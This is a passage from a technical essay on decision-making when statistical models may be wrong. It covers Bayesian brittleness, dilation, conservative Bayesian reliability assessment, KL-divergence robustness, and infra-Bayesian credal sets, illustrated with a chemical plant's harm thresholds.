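Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan prove that a natural compromise, admitting only outsiders very close to a hypothesis already in the class, can fail completely. They measure closeness by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, or by a weaker distance. They let each hypothesis move by up to a small distance $\alpha$ and keep its prior weight.

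The main condition is that every hypothesis gives only a tiny probability to any sufficiently small region of outcomes, as most models of continuous quantities do. The prior must also give some probability to every neighbourhood in the original class. Then, for any $\alpha$ above zero, fine enough measurements make the posterior averages range at least as widely as the quantity of interest does across that class. This holds for any number of observations, whatever their values. Two analysts with almost identical models and the same data can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

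Their example concerns the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, after one measurement of 0.5. Each hypothesis has a parameter $\theta$, and the mean rises from near 0 to near 1 as $\theta$ increases. With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. A second model is identical, except that every hypothesis with $\theta$ below 0.999 has a narrow gap around 0.5 where its density is about a billion times lower. The gap can be as narrow as the measurement's precision allows, so the two models can be as close as anyone likes. But the measurement fell in the gap, so nearly all the posterior weight moves to hypotheses with $\theta$ above 0.999, and the estimate is close to 1. A similar change would make it close to 0.

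A second theorem, in Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's longer paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), doesn't require the models to be close. The analyst specifies a prior for the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments, and leaves the rest of the prior unspecified. With fine enough measurements, the posterior estimate of the mean can still be anything from 0 to 1.

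When the highest posterior average harm equals the highest harm under any hypothesis in the class, the result is Wald's worst case again, and the evidence no longer affects it.

The theorems don't cover every problem. Bayesian answers are stable when there are finitely many possible outcomes and the analyst's errors are small. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is 0.91. If the other coins actually land heads only 49 per cent of the time, the correct probability is 0.93.

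One objection is that the worst priors depend on the data, since nobody would have cut a gap at 0.5 before seeing the measurement. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst priors always depend on the data in robust Bayesian analysis, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole approach. The worst prior depends on the data in the contamination example too, where the data determine that B is worse than C. But B was on the list of hypotheses before the data arrived, while the gap was chosen afterwards. This difference seems a good reason to fix the list in advance.

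Another objection is that the worst priors make the observed data absurdly improbable. Owhadi and colleagues answer by limiting how much the probability of the data can vary between hypotheses. They take a quantity whose highest prior average is 0.5 and require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor of $\alpha$ of a reference value. With $\alpha = 1$, the data are equally likely under every hypothesis, so the bound stays at 0.5 and nobody learns anything. With $\alpha = 2$, the highest posterior average is 0.8, and with $\alpha = 10$ it is 0.99. If the limit is instead a factor $\gamma$ for each of $n$ observations, the bound is

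$$\frac{1}{1 + \gamma^{-2n}}$$

A tolerance of 1 per cent gives 0.88 after 100 observations and more than 0.9999 after 500. The worst prior relies on the same differences in likelihood that make learning possible.

*On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) proves that small enough changes to a prior change the posterior at most in proportion, and explains why this doesn't contradict brittleness. With the likelihoods fixed, shifting a little prior weight has a limited effect, as in the step from 0.051 to 0.057. A gap, however, divides the likelihood of the observed value by a billion, even though it barely changes the distribution as a whole.

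Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case bounds for one data set aren't the only measure of robustness. An analyst could instead fix two priors in advance and ask how often their posteriors would differ over many possible data sets. This test is less demanding, but they warn that arbitrarily small changes to a prior near the truth can determine whether its posterior converges to the truth.

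### When evidence widens the range

They also describe brittleness as an extreme case of *dilation*, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) says dilation occurs when, whatever is observed, the range of probabilities for an event after the observation contains the range before it.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads with an unknown probability $p$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that the coins match is $0.5p + 0.5(1-p)$, which is 0.5 for every $p$. If the first coin lands heads, the probability of a match becomes $p$, and if it lands tails, it becomes $1-p$. In both cases, the range of possible values for the probability of a match widens from 0.5 alone to anything from 0 to 1.

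Suppose a match means harm, and the decision-maker refuses any action whose worst-case probability of harm exceeds 0.60. They would approve the action before seeing the first coin and refuse it afterwards, however the coin landed. If they want the action to go ahead, they should be willing to pay to avoid seeing the coin, even though the information is free and accurate.

The wide range is defensible in itself, because the second coin's bias is irrelevant until the fair coin lands, and then everything depends on it. The problem is that a worst-case rule treats these two states of knowledge so differently. Unrestricted contamination also widens the range after the data in the three-hypothesis example. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and outsiders allowed, the average harm lies between 0.36 and 0.46 before the data. Afterwards, if outsiders can fit a hundred times better than A, it lies between 0.002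 and 0.97.

Other updating rules can avoid dilation, but *Judicious Judgment* shows that they may narrow the range whatever is observed, "as if some knowledge is created out of thin air". *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) studies this narrowing. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities* adds further levels of probability over the members of the set, which largely removes dilation for ordinary events. This gives up part of the original idea, since the analyst must then say how probable the different priors are.

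### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess safety-critical software use a more workable version of the worst case over priors, called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states a few beliefs they can justify and takes the worst prior consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, credit the method to Peter Bishop and colleagues, who published it in 2011. Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo later applied it to software that might contain no faults.

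*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses the method to calculate how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to support a claim that they are as safe as human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ fatal events per mile. Suppose the manufacturer aims for a rate a hundred times lower, $t = 1.09 \times 10^{-10}$, and before road testing the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the cars meet this goal. The assessor's only other assumption about the prior is that the failure rate is at least $10^{-15}$ per mile.

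With no fatalities in $n$ miles, the worst prior has only two points. It puts $\theta$ at $t$, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above $p$, where unsafe cars are most likely to have a clean record. The confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is then at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-t)^n}{\theta\,(1-t)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For this to reach 95 per cent, the cars need to drive 69 million miles if $\theta$ is 0.9 and 476 million if $\theta$ is 0.1. An earlier RAND Corporation study, which used no prior, gave a figure of 275 million. Taking the worst case over priors can therefore require less evidence than a standard method when the assessor has strong grounds for confidence beforehand. But the lower mileage is justified only if the 0.9 is, and no amount of driving would support a claim stricter than the manufacturer's goal.

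The calculation avoids the vacuous result of unrestricted contamination because every hypothesis must have a constant failure rate, with each mile independent of the others. This keeps any hypothesis from fitting the record arbitrarily well, and the stated belief keeps some of the prior probability on safe cars.

The method can still be much stricter than an ordinary prior. Salako and Muhammad consider software that must have about a 99 per cent probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. A uniform prior on the failure probability requires 4,602 successful demands. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability, divided at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, the requirement rises to 46,861. With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many successes follow.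 This is because the worst prior gives software in the better range a failure probability of zero, so one failure rules out that range.

The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one measure of reliability and reuses it for another will be too optimistic.

### Doubts about the statistical model

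Taking the worst prior gives no protection if the assumption of independent failures is wrong. Salako and Zhao therefore add a parameter for dependence between successive demands and let the assessor state how much they doubt independence. Their results show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the claim is that software fails on fewer than one demand in 100, and there are three possibilities:

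- With prior 0.90, it fails independently on one demand in 10,000.
- With prior 0.09, it fails independently on one demand in 100.
- With prior 0.01, it has a 1 per cent chance of failing on every demand in the test and otherwise never fails.

Confidence in the claim rises from 0.90 to 0.99 after 1,000 demands without failure, but falls to 0.004 after 100,000. Software that fails on one demand in 10,000 should have failed about ten times in 100,000 demands, so a perfect record is evidence for the third possibility. Ten scattered failures would have raised confidence almost to 1. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) similarly finds that a record without failures can justify less confidence than one with some.

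Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find the same pattern in a more general model of dependence. If there is any doubt that failures are independent, worst-case confidence first rises as the clean record grows, but eventually falls to zero. The smaller the doubt, the longer confidence stays close to what it would be if failures were independent.

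They mainly study missing detail in the data. A monitor in a self-driving car can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that it failed. Suppose the monitor has made about $9 \times 10^{11}$ correct decisions and then fails once. If the assessor ignores the type of failure, about $10^{10}$ further successes restore 95 per cent confidence. If the assessor considers the type and assumes each type has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$, about $10^{13}$ further successes are needed. If the assessor assumes a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of successes is enough, because a good monitor might never make the kind of error that occurred.

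The calculation that ignores the type is conservative for its own model but far too optimistic for the more detailed one. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar result by Popov (2026), in which a conservative analysis that ignored a vehicle's operating modes was sometimes less cautious than an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them. When the types of past failures are unknown, they propose calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. This method requires the assessor to know already which distinctions the log left out.

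## Taking the worst case around each hypothesis

Taking the worst case over priors changes the weight of each hypothesis but not the hypotheses themselves. Once A is the only hypothesis left for the chemical plant, the higher temperature has a harm probability of 0.001 under every prior, although the true probability is 0.30. The decision-maker can add a second layer of caution by treating each hypothesis as an approximation. They imagine an adversary who can alter the hypothesis's probabilities within some limit, and judge the action by the worst alteration. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed this approach for economics from earlier work in control theory.

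### A ball or a penalty

One way to limit the adversary is with a ball. The adversary may choose any distribution $p$ whose KL divergence from the hypothesis $h$ is at most a radius $\varepsilon$. The decision-maker then acts on

$$\max_{p:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, h) \leq \varepsilon} \; p(H = 1)$$

Hansen and Sargent's *multiplier* form has no fixed limit, but charges the adversary $\lambda$ for each nat of divergence. If $q$ is the harm probability under $h$, the result has a closed form:

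$$\max_{p} \Big\{ p(H=1) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, h) \Big\} = \lambda \log\big(1 - q + q\,e^{1/\lambda}\big)$$

For a graded loss $L$, the right-hand side becomes $\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_h[e^{L/\lambda}]$. A large $\lambda$ penalizes alterations heavily, so the result stays close to $q$. A small $\lambda$ corresponds to greater concern that the hypothesis is wrong.

The table applies both forms to the harm outcome at the higher temperature. If the managers compare the adjusted value with their usual threshold of 0.10, they would refuse whenever the harm probability under a single hypothesis exceeds the value in the last column.

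| Adjustment | A | B | Managers refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ball, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 0.008 | 0.47 | 0.063 |
| Ball, $\varepsilon = 0.37$ | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.001 |
| Ball, $\varepsilon = 1.46$ | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.00000002 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.0017 | 0.52 | 0.061 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.027 | 0.82 | 0.0044 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.00008 |

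A's estimate reaches the true value of 0.30 only when the ball's radius is about 1.46 nats. At that radius, the managers would refuse almost anything, including an action with a harm probability of one in ten million. In the penalty form, the adversary multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{1/\lambda}$, which grows quickly as $\lambda$ falls, from about 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$ to about 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

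The penalised value is not a probability of harm. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the adversary raises A's harm probability to 0.96, and subtracting the penalty of 0.64 leaves 0.31, which is close to the true 0.30 only by coincidence.

The penalised value does give a bound, however. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) note in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* that the expected loss under any distribution $p$ is at most the penalised value plus $\lambda$ times the divergence of $p$ from the hypothesis. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the true harm probability is therefore at most $0.31 + 0.1 \times 1.46$, or 0.46. This bound weakens steadily as the hypothesis gets worse, which partly answers the complaint that a guarantee based on a true hypothesis doesn't degrade gracefully. But the managers can't calculate the bound, because they don't know the divergence between A and the truth about harm.

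### Why ordinary data don't give the radius

The managers might try to estimate the radius from the routine tests. A's divergence from the truth is 0.0099 nats per test, and with enough tests they could measure this quite accurately by comparing the observed rate with A's prediction. A ball of that radius would raise the harm estimate only to about 0.008. The radius they need is about 150 times as large, and they could not learn this from the test results.

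The worst case also depends on what the ball surrounds. In the table, the radius limits the error about harm in a single trial of the higher temperature. The managers could instead put a ball of radius 0.01 around A's predictions for the whole record. Errors about rare situations add little to that divergence, so if trials of the higher temperature make up a fraction $s$ of the observations, the adversary can use up to $0.01/s$ nats on each one. If one observation in 150 is a trial, the adversary can raise the probability of harm to 0.30. If fewer than one in 700 is, the adversary can make harm certain, whereas the same radius applied to a single trial allows a probability of only 0.008.

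A KL ball also cannot correct a hypothesis that gives harm a probability of exactly zero. Any alteration that makes harm possible has infinite divergence from that hypothesis, so the adjusted value stays at zero for every $\varepsilon$ and every positive $\lambda$.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

The criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combines a worst case around each hypothesis with a worst case over the class. They call the hypotheses that someone has substantive reasons to propose *structured models*, and all other distributions *unstructured models*. Nobody believes in a particular unstructured model. Together these models form what they call a "protective belt" around the structured ones, and each matters less the further it lies from them. In terms of loss, the criterion with a KL penalty gives an action the value

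$$\max_{h \in Q}\; \max_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[L] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, h) \Big\}$$

where $Q$ is the set of structured models. The inner maximum expresses the fear that $h$ is only approximately right, and the outer one expresses ambiguity about which $h$ to use. While both A and B are in $Q$, the value for the higher temperature is 0.52 at $\lambda = 1$. If the managers drop B, it falls to 0.0017.

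Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive the criterion from two rankings of the options. The first contains only comparisons the decision-maker could defend to others. It ranks one action above another only if the first action has the higher penalised evaluation around every structured model, so many pairs are left unranked. The second ranking governs actual choices, so it has to be complete. An axiom they call *caution* connects the two by requiring that a person who can't defend an uncertain option over a sure one take the sure one.

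As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the inner adjustment disappears and only the worst case over $Q$ remains. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a person misspecification neutral if they prefer whichever of two options has the higher expected utility whenever the structured models agree on which one that is. They prove that only the plain worst case has this property within their family of criteria. By that definition, the plausible-set rule is neutral to misspecification, however small its $\alpha$. It guards against choosing the wrong hypothesis from the list, but not against errors that all the hypotheses share.

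Formenti describes a later version of the theory that drops the caution axiom and allows the outer step to combine the evaluations by rules other than the complete worst case. The managers could, for instance, average the penalised values using the posterior. After 100 tests, when B has a weight of 0.017, this gives 0.32 at $\lambda = 0.1$, compared with 0.91 for the worst case. They could then be very afraid that A is wrong without giving B more weight than the posterior does.

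### What the penalty cannot change

For yes-or-no harm, the inner adjustment has a limited effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, or one based on a similar divergence, if every structured model gives one bet a higher chance of winning than another, the decision-maker never prefers the second bet. So if every hypothesis in $Q$ gives one action a lower harm probability than another, the criterion never prefers the second action, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

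Suppose the current temperature has a harm probability of 0.002 under A and 0.45 under B. Both are higher than for the new temperature, so the criterion favours the new temperature even if the managers are extremely afraid of misspecification. They might reasonably object that they have years of experience with the current temperature and none with the new one. The penalty doesn't reflect that difference because it uses the same $\lambda$ for both actions.

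With a single hypothesis, the adjusted value rises with the harm probability, so adjusting the estimate is equivalent to lowering the threshold for refusal (the last column of the table gives the equivalent thresholds). For the same reason, fear of misspecification around one hypothesis can't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, although a worst case over several hypotheses can.

With graded losses, the penalised value can rank options differently from the average loss. A loss of 1 with probability 0.005 has a smaller average than a certain loss of 0.01, but at $\lambda = 0.1$ its penalised value is 0.47. The certain loss stays at 0.01 because the adversary cannot increase a loss that is the same in every outcome, so the decision-maker prefers it.

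The choice of divergence also matters, especially when harm is rare. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also consider a penalty based on squared differences, which in simple cases adds the variance of the loss divided by $2\lambda$ to its average. For A with $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives 0.006, compared with 0.31 under the KL penalty. The two penalties are nearly equal for small changes to a hypothesis, but making a one-in-a-thousand event likely is a large change, which the squared version penalizes far more heavily. A decision-maker would need a reason to choose between these results, and the routine tests don't provide one.

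### Adding the posterior

*Distributionally robust optimisation* means choosing the action with the best worst case over a set of distributions. Several methods use the posterior to build that set, so it changes as evidence arrives.

Watson and Holmes (2016), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, put the KL ball around the posterior. The worst distribution in the ball multiplies each hypothesis's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with that hypothesis's loss. In the plant, after 200 tests, a radius of 0.01 raises B's weight from 0.0003 to about 0.005 and the average harm probability from 0.0011 to about 0.003. A ball around the posterior can only shift weight between hypotheses already in the class, so using it resembles taking a worst case over priors more than doubting the hypotheses.

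Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023) instead put a ball around each hypothesis, take the worst case within each ball, and average the results using the posterior. After 100 tests with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives the managers a value of about 0.016, roughly twice the ordinary average.

Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, object that this method rewards uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Suppose one manager is sure that the harm probability is 0.2005, and another gives equal weight to 0.001 and 0.40, which average 0.2005. With a radius of 0.01, the first manager's value is 0.26 and the second's is 0.24, so the action looks safer to the manager who knows less. They prove that the value never rises when the posterior becomes more spread out around the same average prediction.

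Their own method first lets the adversary shift the posterior weights by a limited amount. It then computes the average prediction for each permitted set of weights and puts a ball around it. If no weight may grow more than tenfold, the first step gives the average over the worst tenth of the posterior. The manager unsure between 0.001 and 0.40 now gets 0.47, while the one sure of 0.2005 still gets 0.26. The method uses the posterior directly and, like the criterion of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, has separate settings for the two kinds of doubt.

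Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) use the posterior to define a single set. One version contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the hypotheses, averaged over the posterior, is at most $\varepsilon$. If A and B have equal weight, this set is empty when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.23, because every possible harm probability has an average divergence of at least that much from the two. In a later paper, the same three address misspecified models by replacing KL divergence with a distance that compares the averages of many functions of the data. This distance lets the adversary give some probability to an outcome that every hypothesis rules out.

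### A guarantee with a false class

Van Oosten and Wang also prove that their method doesn't underestimate the true value in the long run, even when every hypothesis is false. Let $\mu_0$ be the true distribution of the independent observations and $h^\circ$ the closest hypothesis. The result needs the following:

- There is only one closest hypothesis, and the posterior converges to it.
- The losses are bounded, and the measure of risk changes continuously with their distribution, as the average loss does.
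- The radius satisfies $\varepsilon \geq D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_0 \,\|\, h^\circ)$.

As the posterior converges, the shifted weights also concentrate on $h^\circ$, so the first kind of caution disappears. The ball around $h^\circ$ remains, and by the last condition it contains $\mu_0$, so the worst case over the ball is at least the true value. This result is stronger than the bounds that hold only for the closest hypothesis, because it holds for the truth.

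But the divergence in the last condition covers the whole state of the world that the loss depends on. The theorem assumes that each observation reveals that state, and the plant's routine tests don't. If every observation showed both a test result and an independent trial of the new temperature, A's divergence from the truth would be 1.47 nats and B's would be 0.07. B would then be the closest hypothesis, and its own harm probability of 0.40 would already be above the true 0.30.

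With tests alone, the posterior converges to A. If the managers use a radius of 0.01 and allow weights to grow tenfold, the method gives 0.012 after 200 tests, and they approve. The managers haven't met the theorem's condition, so this case doesn't contradict it. The theorem assumes that the truth lies within a known distance of the class instead of inside it, but for an untried action that is about as hard to check.

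### When fear of error leaves the best procedure unchanged

Andrews and colleagues study a researcher who wants to estimate some quantity, such as the average effect of a treatment, but doubts the model of how the data arose. The quantity must have a true value even if the model is wrong. The harm probability at the higher temperature does, because how dangerous that temperature is doesn't depend on anyone's model.

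Andrews and colleagues judge an estimator by its worst-case expected loss over data distributions, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model. By the closed form, a researcher who trusted the model but replaced each loss $L$ by $e^{L/\lambda}$ would rank estimators the same way. If overestimates and underestimates of the same size give equal losses, and larger errors give larger losses, the same is true of the exponentiated loss. By a classical result, the usual maximum-likelihood estimator is then best for both losses in large samples. For squared-error loss, they show that fear of misspecification makes the expected performance look worse but doesn't change which estimator to use.

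According to Andrews and colleagues, independent work by Adusumilli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of symmetric losses and for decisions about which treatment to assign. Both papers assume an adversary who can alter any aspect of the data, subject to a penalty. The conclusion can fail when the researcher trusts some parts of the model more than others.

Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a trial conducted by two teams, where the researcher fully trusts only the first team. They forbid the adversary from changing certain features of the first team's data and penalize other changes. If the protected features are only averages, pooling both teams' data in the usual way is still best under squared-error loss. If the adversary must also preserve their variances and covariances, the best estimate adjusts the pooled one using the trusted data. Protecting more features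 doesn't improve the worst-case result.

These findings give little reassurance about rare harm, where losses are seldom symmetric. Suppose that the loss from underestimating a danger is nine times the loss from overestimating it by the same amount, and that an overestimate of one standard error has a loss of 1. If the estimate has a normal error, a researcher who trusts the model should add a margin of 1.28 standard errors. With the exponentiated loss, the best margin rises to 1.46 standard errors at $\lambda = 9$ and to 4.2 at $\lambda = 1$, so fear of misspecification now changes the decision a great deal.

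Even that margin shrinks with the standard error as data accumulate. This is appropriate if the model's errors are small enough to be hard to detect in the sample, and Andrews and colleagues explain that a fixed $\lambda$ tends to imply such errors. Divergence adds up over independent observations, so for the total to stay constant, the divergence per observation must shrink like $1/n$. A's divergence per test doesn't shrink. Its total is about 1 nat after 100 tests and 10 nats after 1,000, so at a fixed $\lambda$ the penalty for considering the truth keeps growing. We can therefore learn little from the results about a hypothesis that is wrong by a fixed amount, and nothing about an action on which the data have no bearing.

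### Choosing the radius or the penalty

Economists who use Hansen and Sargent's penalty often choose $\lambda$ so that the adversary's distribution would be hard to distinguish from the original hypothesis using the available data. This is sensible for quantities in the data, but the routine tests are equally compatible with every harm probability from 0 to 1 at the higher temperature, so the method allows any of them.

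The managers could instead find the smallest radius that would change their decision. Under A, the estimate reaches the threshold of 0.10 at a radius of about 0.37 nats. Few people have intuitions about nats, but this means the managers should refuse if A might understate the harm probability by a factor of 100. For yes-or-no harm, stating such a factor directly seems better than choosing $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$, because an engineer can compare it with how far off earlier models were when someone first tried a new operating condition.

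Andrews and colleagues look for estimators that perform reasonably without the researcher having to choose $\lambda$. In one case, the researcher has an efficient estimator that misspecification may distort and a second that is immune to misspecification but has twice the variance. Simple combinations of the two, which rely more on the second when they disagree strongly, keep the penalised risk within about 1.5 times the best achievable for every $\lambda$ in a wide range. The managers have no counterpart to the second estimator unless they run trials or find records from a similar plant.

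In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets the data determine how concerned the decision-maker is about misspecification. The decision-maker has a prior over a set of models but fears that the set omits the correct one. This fear fades if one of the models explains past observations well and grows if none does. The decision-maker's long-run behaviour may match ordinary expected utility, a fixed penalty of Hansen and Sargent's kind, or the plain worst case, depending on how quickly unexplained evidence makes them dissatisfied.

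In the plant, suppose the managers have dropped B and set $1/\lambda$ equal to the total, in nats, by which the best-fitting test rate outperforms A's prediction. If half of the tests are positive, that total is about 2 after 200 tests, and the penalised harm value is 0.003. The harm value passes the refusal threshold after about 700 tests and reaches 0.31 after 1,000. The managers eventually refuse because A explains the tests increasingly badly, whereas under the ordinary posterior A only becomes more probable. If they used the average misfit per test instead of the total, $\lambda$ would settle at a constant value. If they divided the total by something that grew faster than the number of tests, their concern would disappear.

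This is the most appealing way to set $\lambda$ when a model's errors tend to occur together, since a model that fails on ordinary data deserves less trust elsewhere. But if A predicted the tests perfectly and were still wrong about the higher temperature, the managers' concern would fade and the estimate would stay at 0.001. If A were wrong about the tests but right about the temperature, the managers would refuse a safe action.

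Lanzani also finds that this kind of concern can cause behaviour to cycle. This could happen if a worried decision-maker retreats to a familiar action whose results the model explains well, becomes less concerned, and then returns to the action that had exposed the model's faults. In each cycle, the managers would run the plant at the dangerous temperature again.

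## Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A ball around a hypothesis allows for errors in any of its predictions, and the managers of the chemical plant had no good way to choose the radius. But they may know which of their predictions are guesses. For example, an engineer might understand how heat damages the equipment without knowing how often a routine test will be positive. Another repair is to let a hypothesis restrict only the features of the world that someone understands. The hypothesis is then a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of a single distribution.

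Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have built a theory of learning and decision on this idea, called *infra-Bayesianism*. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (posted under the forum names Diffractor and Vanessa), they presented it as an answer to the problem that the true distribution may lie outside the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that enlarging the class is not enough, because the physical world is far more complex than any agent in it, and a class with an exact description of the world would be too large to use. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) add in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that the presence of other learners makes the problem worse. Two players may each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and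 then at least one player's assumption is false.

### Predictable bits and arbitrary bits

The idea of representing belief with a set of distributions is much older. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces it to Isaac Levi's work on credal sets and Peter Walley's theory of *imprecise probability*. Walley describes a belief by its *lower previsions*, which give the lowest expected value of each quantity over the set. The sets are convex and contain their boundaries. Requiring this doesn't restrict the theory, because adding boundary points and mixtures to a set doesn't change any lowest expected value.

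In the standard example, an agent sees one bit a day. The even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 0.9, and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the agent could know. A complete hypothesis must still assign probabilities to the odd bits. Suppose one hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 0.9 on even days and 0.5 on odd days, and its only rival gives 0.7 and 0.8. If 80 per cent of the odd bits are 1, the rival gains about 0.076 nats over the first, on average, for every pair of days. With equal priors, the expected log odds after 100 pairs correspond to about 2,000 to 1 against the first hypothesis, even though it is exactly right about the even bits.

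The partial hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.9, whatever bits came before. It allows any behaviour of the odd-numbered bits.

Averaging over this set to get a single distribution runs into technical trouble when the space has infinitely many dimensions, as Kosoy first replied when the host of the podcast AXRP suggested it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An average also adds a prediction that nobody had grounds for. Suppose it treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, and someone offers a bet that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the next bit is 1. On an odd day, the expected gain under the average is 0.05, so the agent accepts. If whoever offers the bet also controls the odd bits, the agent loses 0.45 every time. An agent using the credal set bets only on even days, because the worst-case result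 is a loss of 0.45 on odd days and an expected gain of 0.45 on even days.

### What a partial hypothesis promises

In general, a partial hypothesis $h$ assigns to each action $a$ a credal set $h(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. On each round the agent acts, and nature then draws the outcome from any distribution in the set. Nature's choice may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened. With reward $r(a,o)$ for outcome $o$, the hypothesis gives each action a worst-case value and has a *maximin value* of its own:

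$$v_h(a) = \min_{p \in h(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p}[r(a,o)], \qquad V_h = \max_a v_h(a)$$

This is maxmin expected utility applied within a single hypothesis.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example about timing traffic lights. Two roads lead out of a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The hypothesis specifies the expected traffic on the third road and the expected total number of trips that residents make. It doesn't specify how those trips divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. A cautious planner can give both crossings the same timing, because the residents' total waiting time then doesn't depend on where they go.

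The theory replaces realizability with a weaker condition. A hypothesis is true if nature's distribution lies in its set on every round, for every action and after every history. At least one hypothesis in the class must be true in this sense, but several can be, since a vague hypothesis may contain a precise one. The measure of success is *regret*, the amount by which the agent's total expected reward over $T$ rounds falls short of the promised value:

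$$R_T = T\,V_h - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t, o_t)\right]$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every true hypothesis, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to or exceeds the highest maximin value among them. The agent may do much better than this if nature isn't adversarial, but it isn't guaranteed to match the best action in hindsight.

### Keeping a plan after an observation

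In the earlier example of dilation, a match between a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias $p$ means harm, and the decision-maker approves the action before the fair coin lands but refuses it afterwards. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this reversal by recording what each distribution implied for the histories that didn't occur. It represents each member of the set by a pair $(m, b)$, known as an *a-measure*. The part $m$ holds probabilities, which need not add up to one, and $b$ is an offset in units of utility. Initially $b$ is zero. After an observation $L$, the rule changes the pair to

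$$m' = m \text{ restricted to } L, \qquad b' = b + \sum_{o \notin L} m(o)\, g(o)$$

where $g(o)$ is the utility that the agent's plan would have earned in the unrealised history $o$. The agent then chooses the option $f$ with the highest value of

$$\min_{(m', b')} \Big( \sum_{o \in L} m'(o)\, f(o) + b' \Big)$$

A final shift and rescaling puts the values back on the original scale without changing their order.

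For the two coins, let avoiding harm have utility 1, harm 0, and refusal 0.40, which matches the earlier refusal threshold of 0.60. The plan is to act however the fair coin lands. Suppose it lands heads. Acting now contributes $0.5(1-p)$, and the offset for the tails that didn't occur adds $0.5p$, so the total is 0.50 for every $p$. Refusing now would give $0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5p$, which is only 0.20 in the worst case. The decision-maker therefore acts, as planned.

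If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses as it would under Bayes' rule. But when the set contains several, the offset can change the choice, so the decision after heads depends on the plan for tails. If the agent had planned to refuse after tails, refusing after heads would also be better, with a value of 0.40 against 0.20. The agent must therefore choose a whole policy in advance. For this reason, Diffractor and Vanessa connect the theory to *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before any observations.

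This consistency is a drawback for a guardrail. After heads, the probability of harm is $p$, which could be 1. The plan keeps the risk at 0.50 on average over both outcomes of the fair coin, but a guardrail that must limit the risk of each action it approves, given everything known at the time, would still have to refuse.

### How quickly the promise is met

Kosoy's 2024 results concern *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. They require four assumptions about the hypotheses and rewards:

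- Each credal set restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are linear equations, not inequalities.
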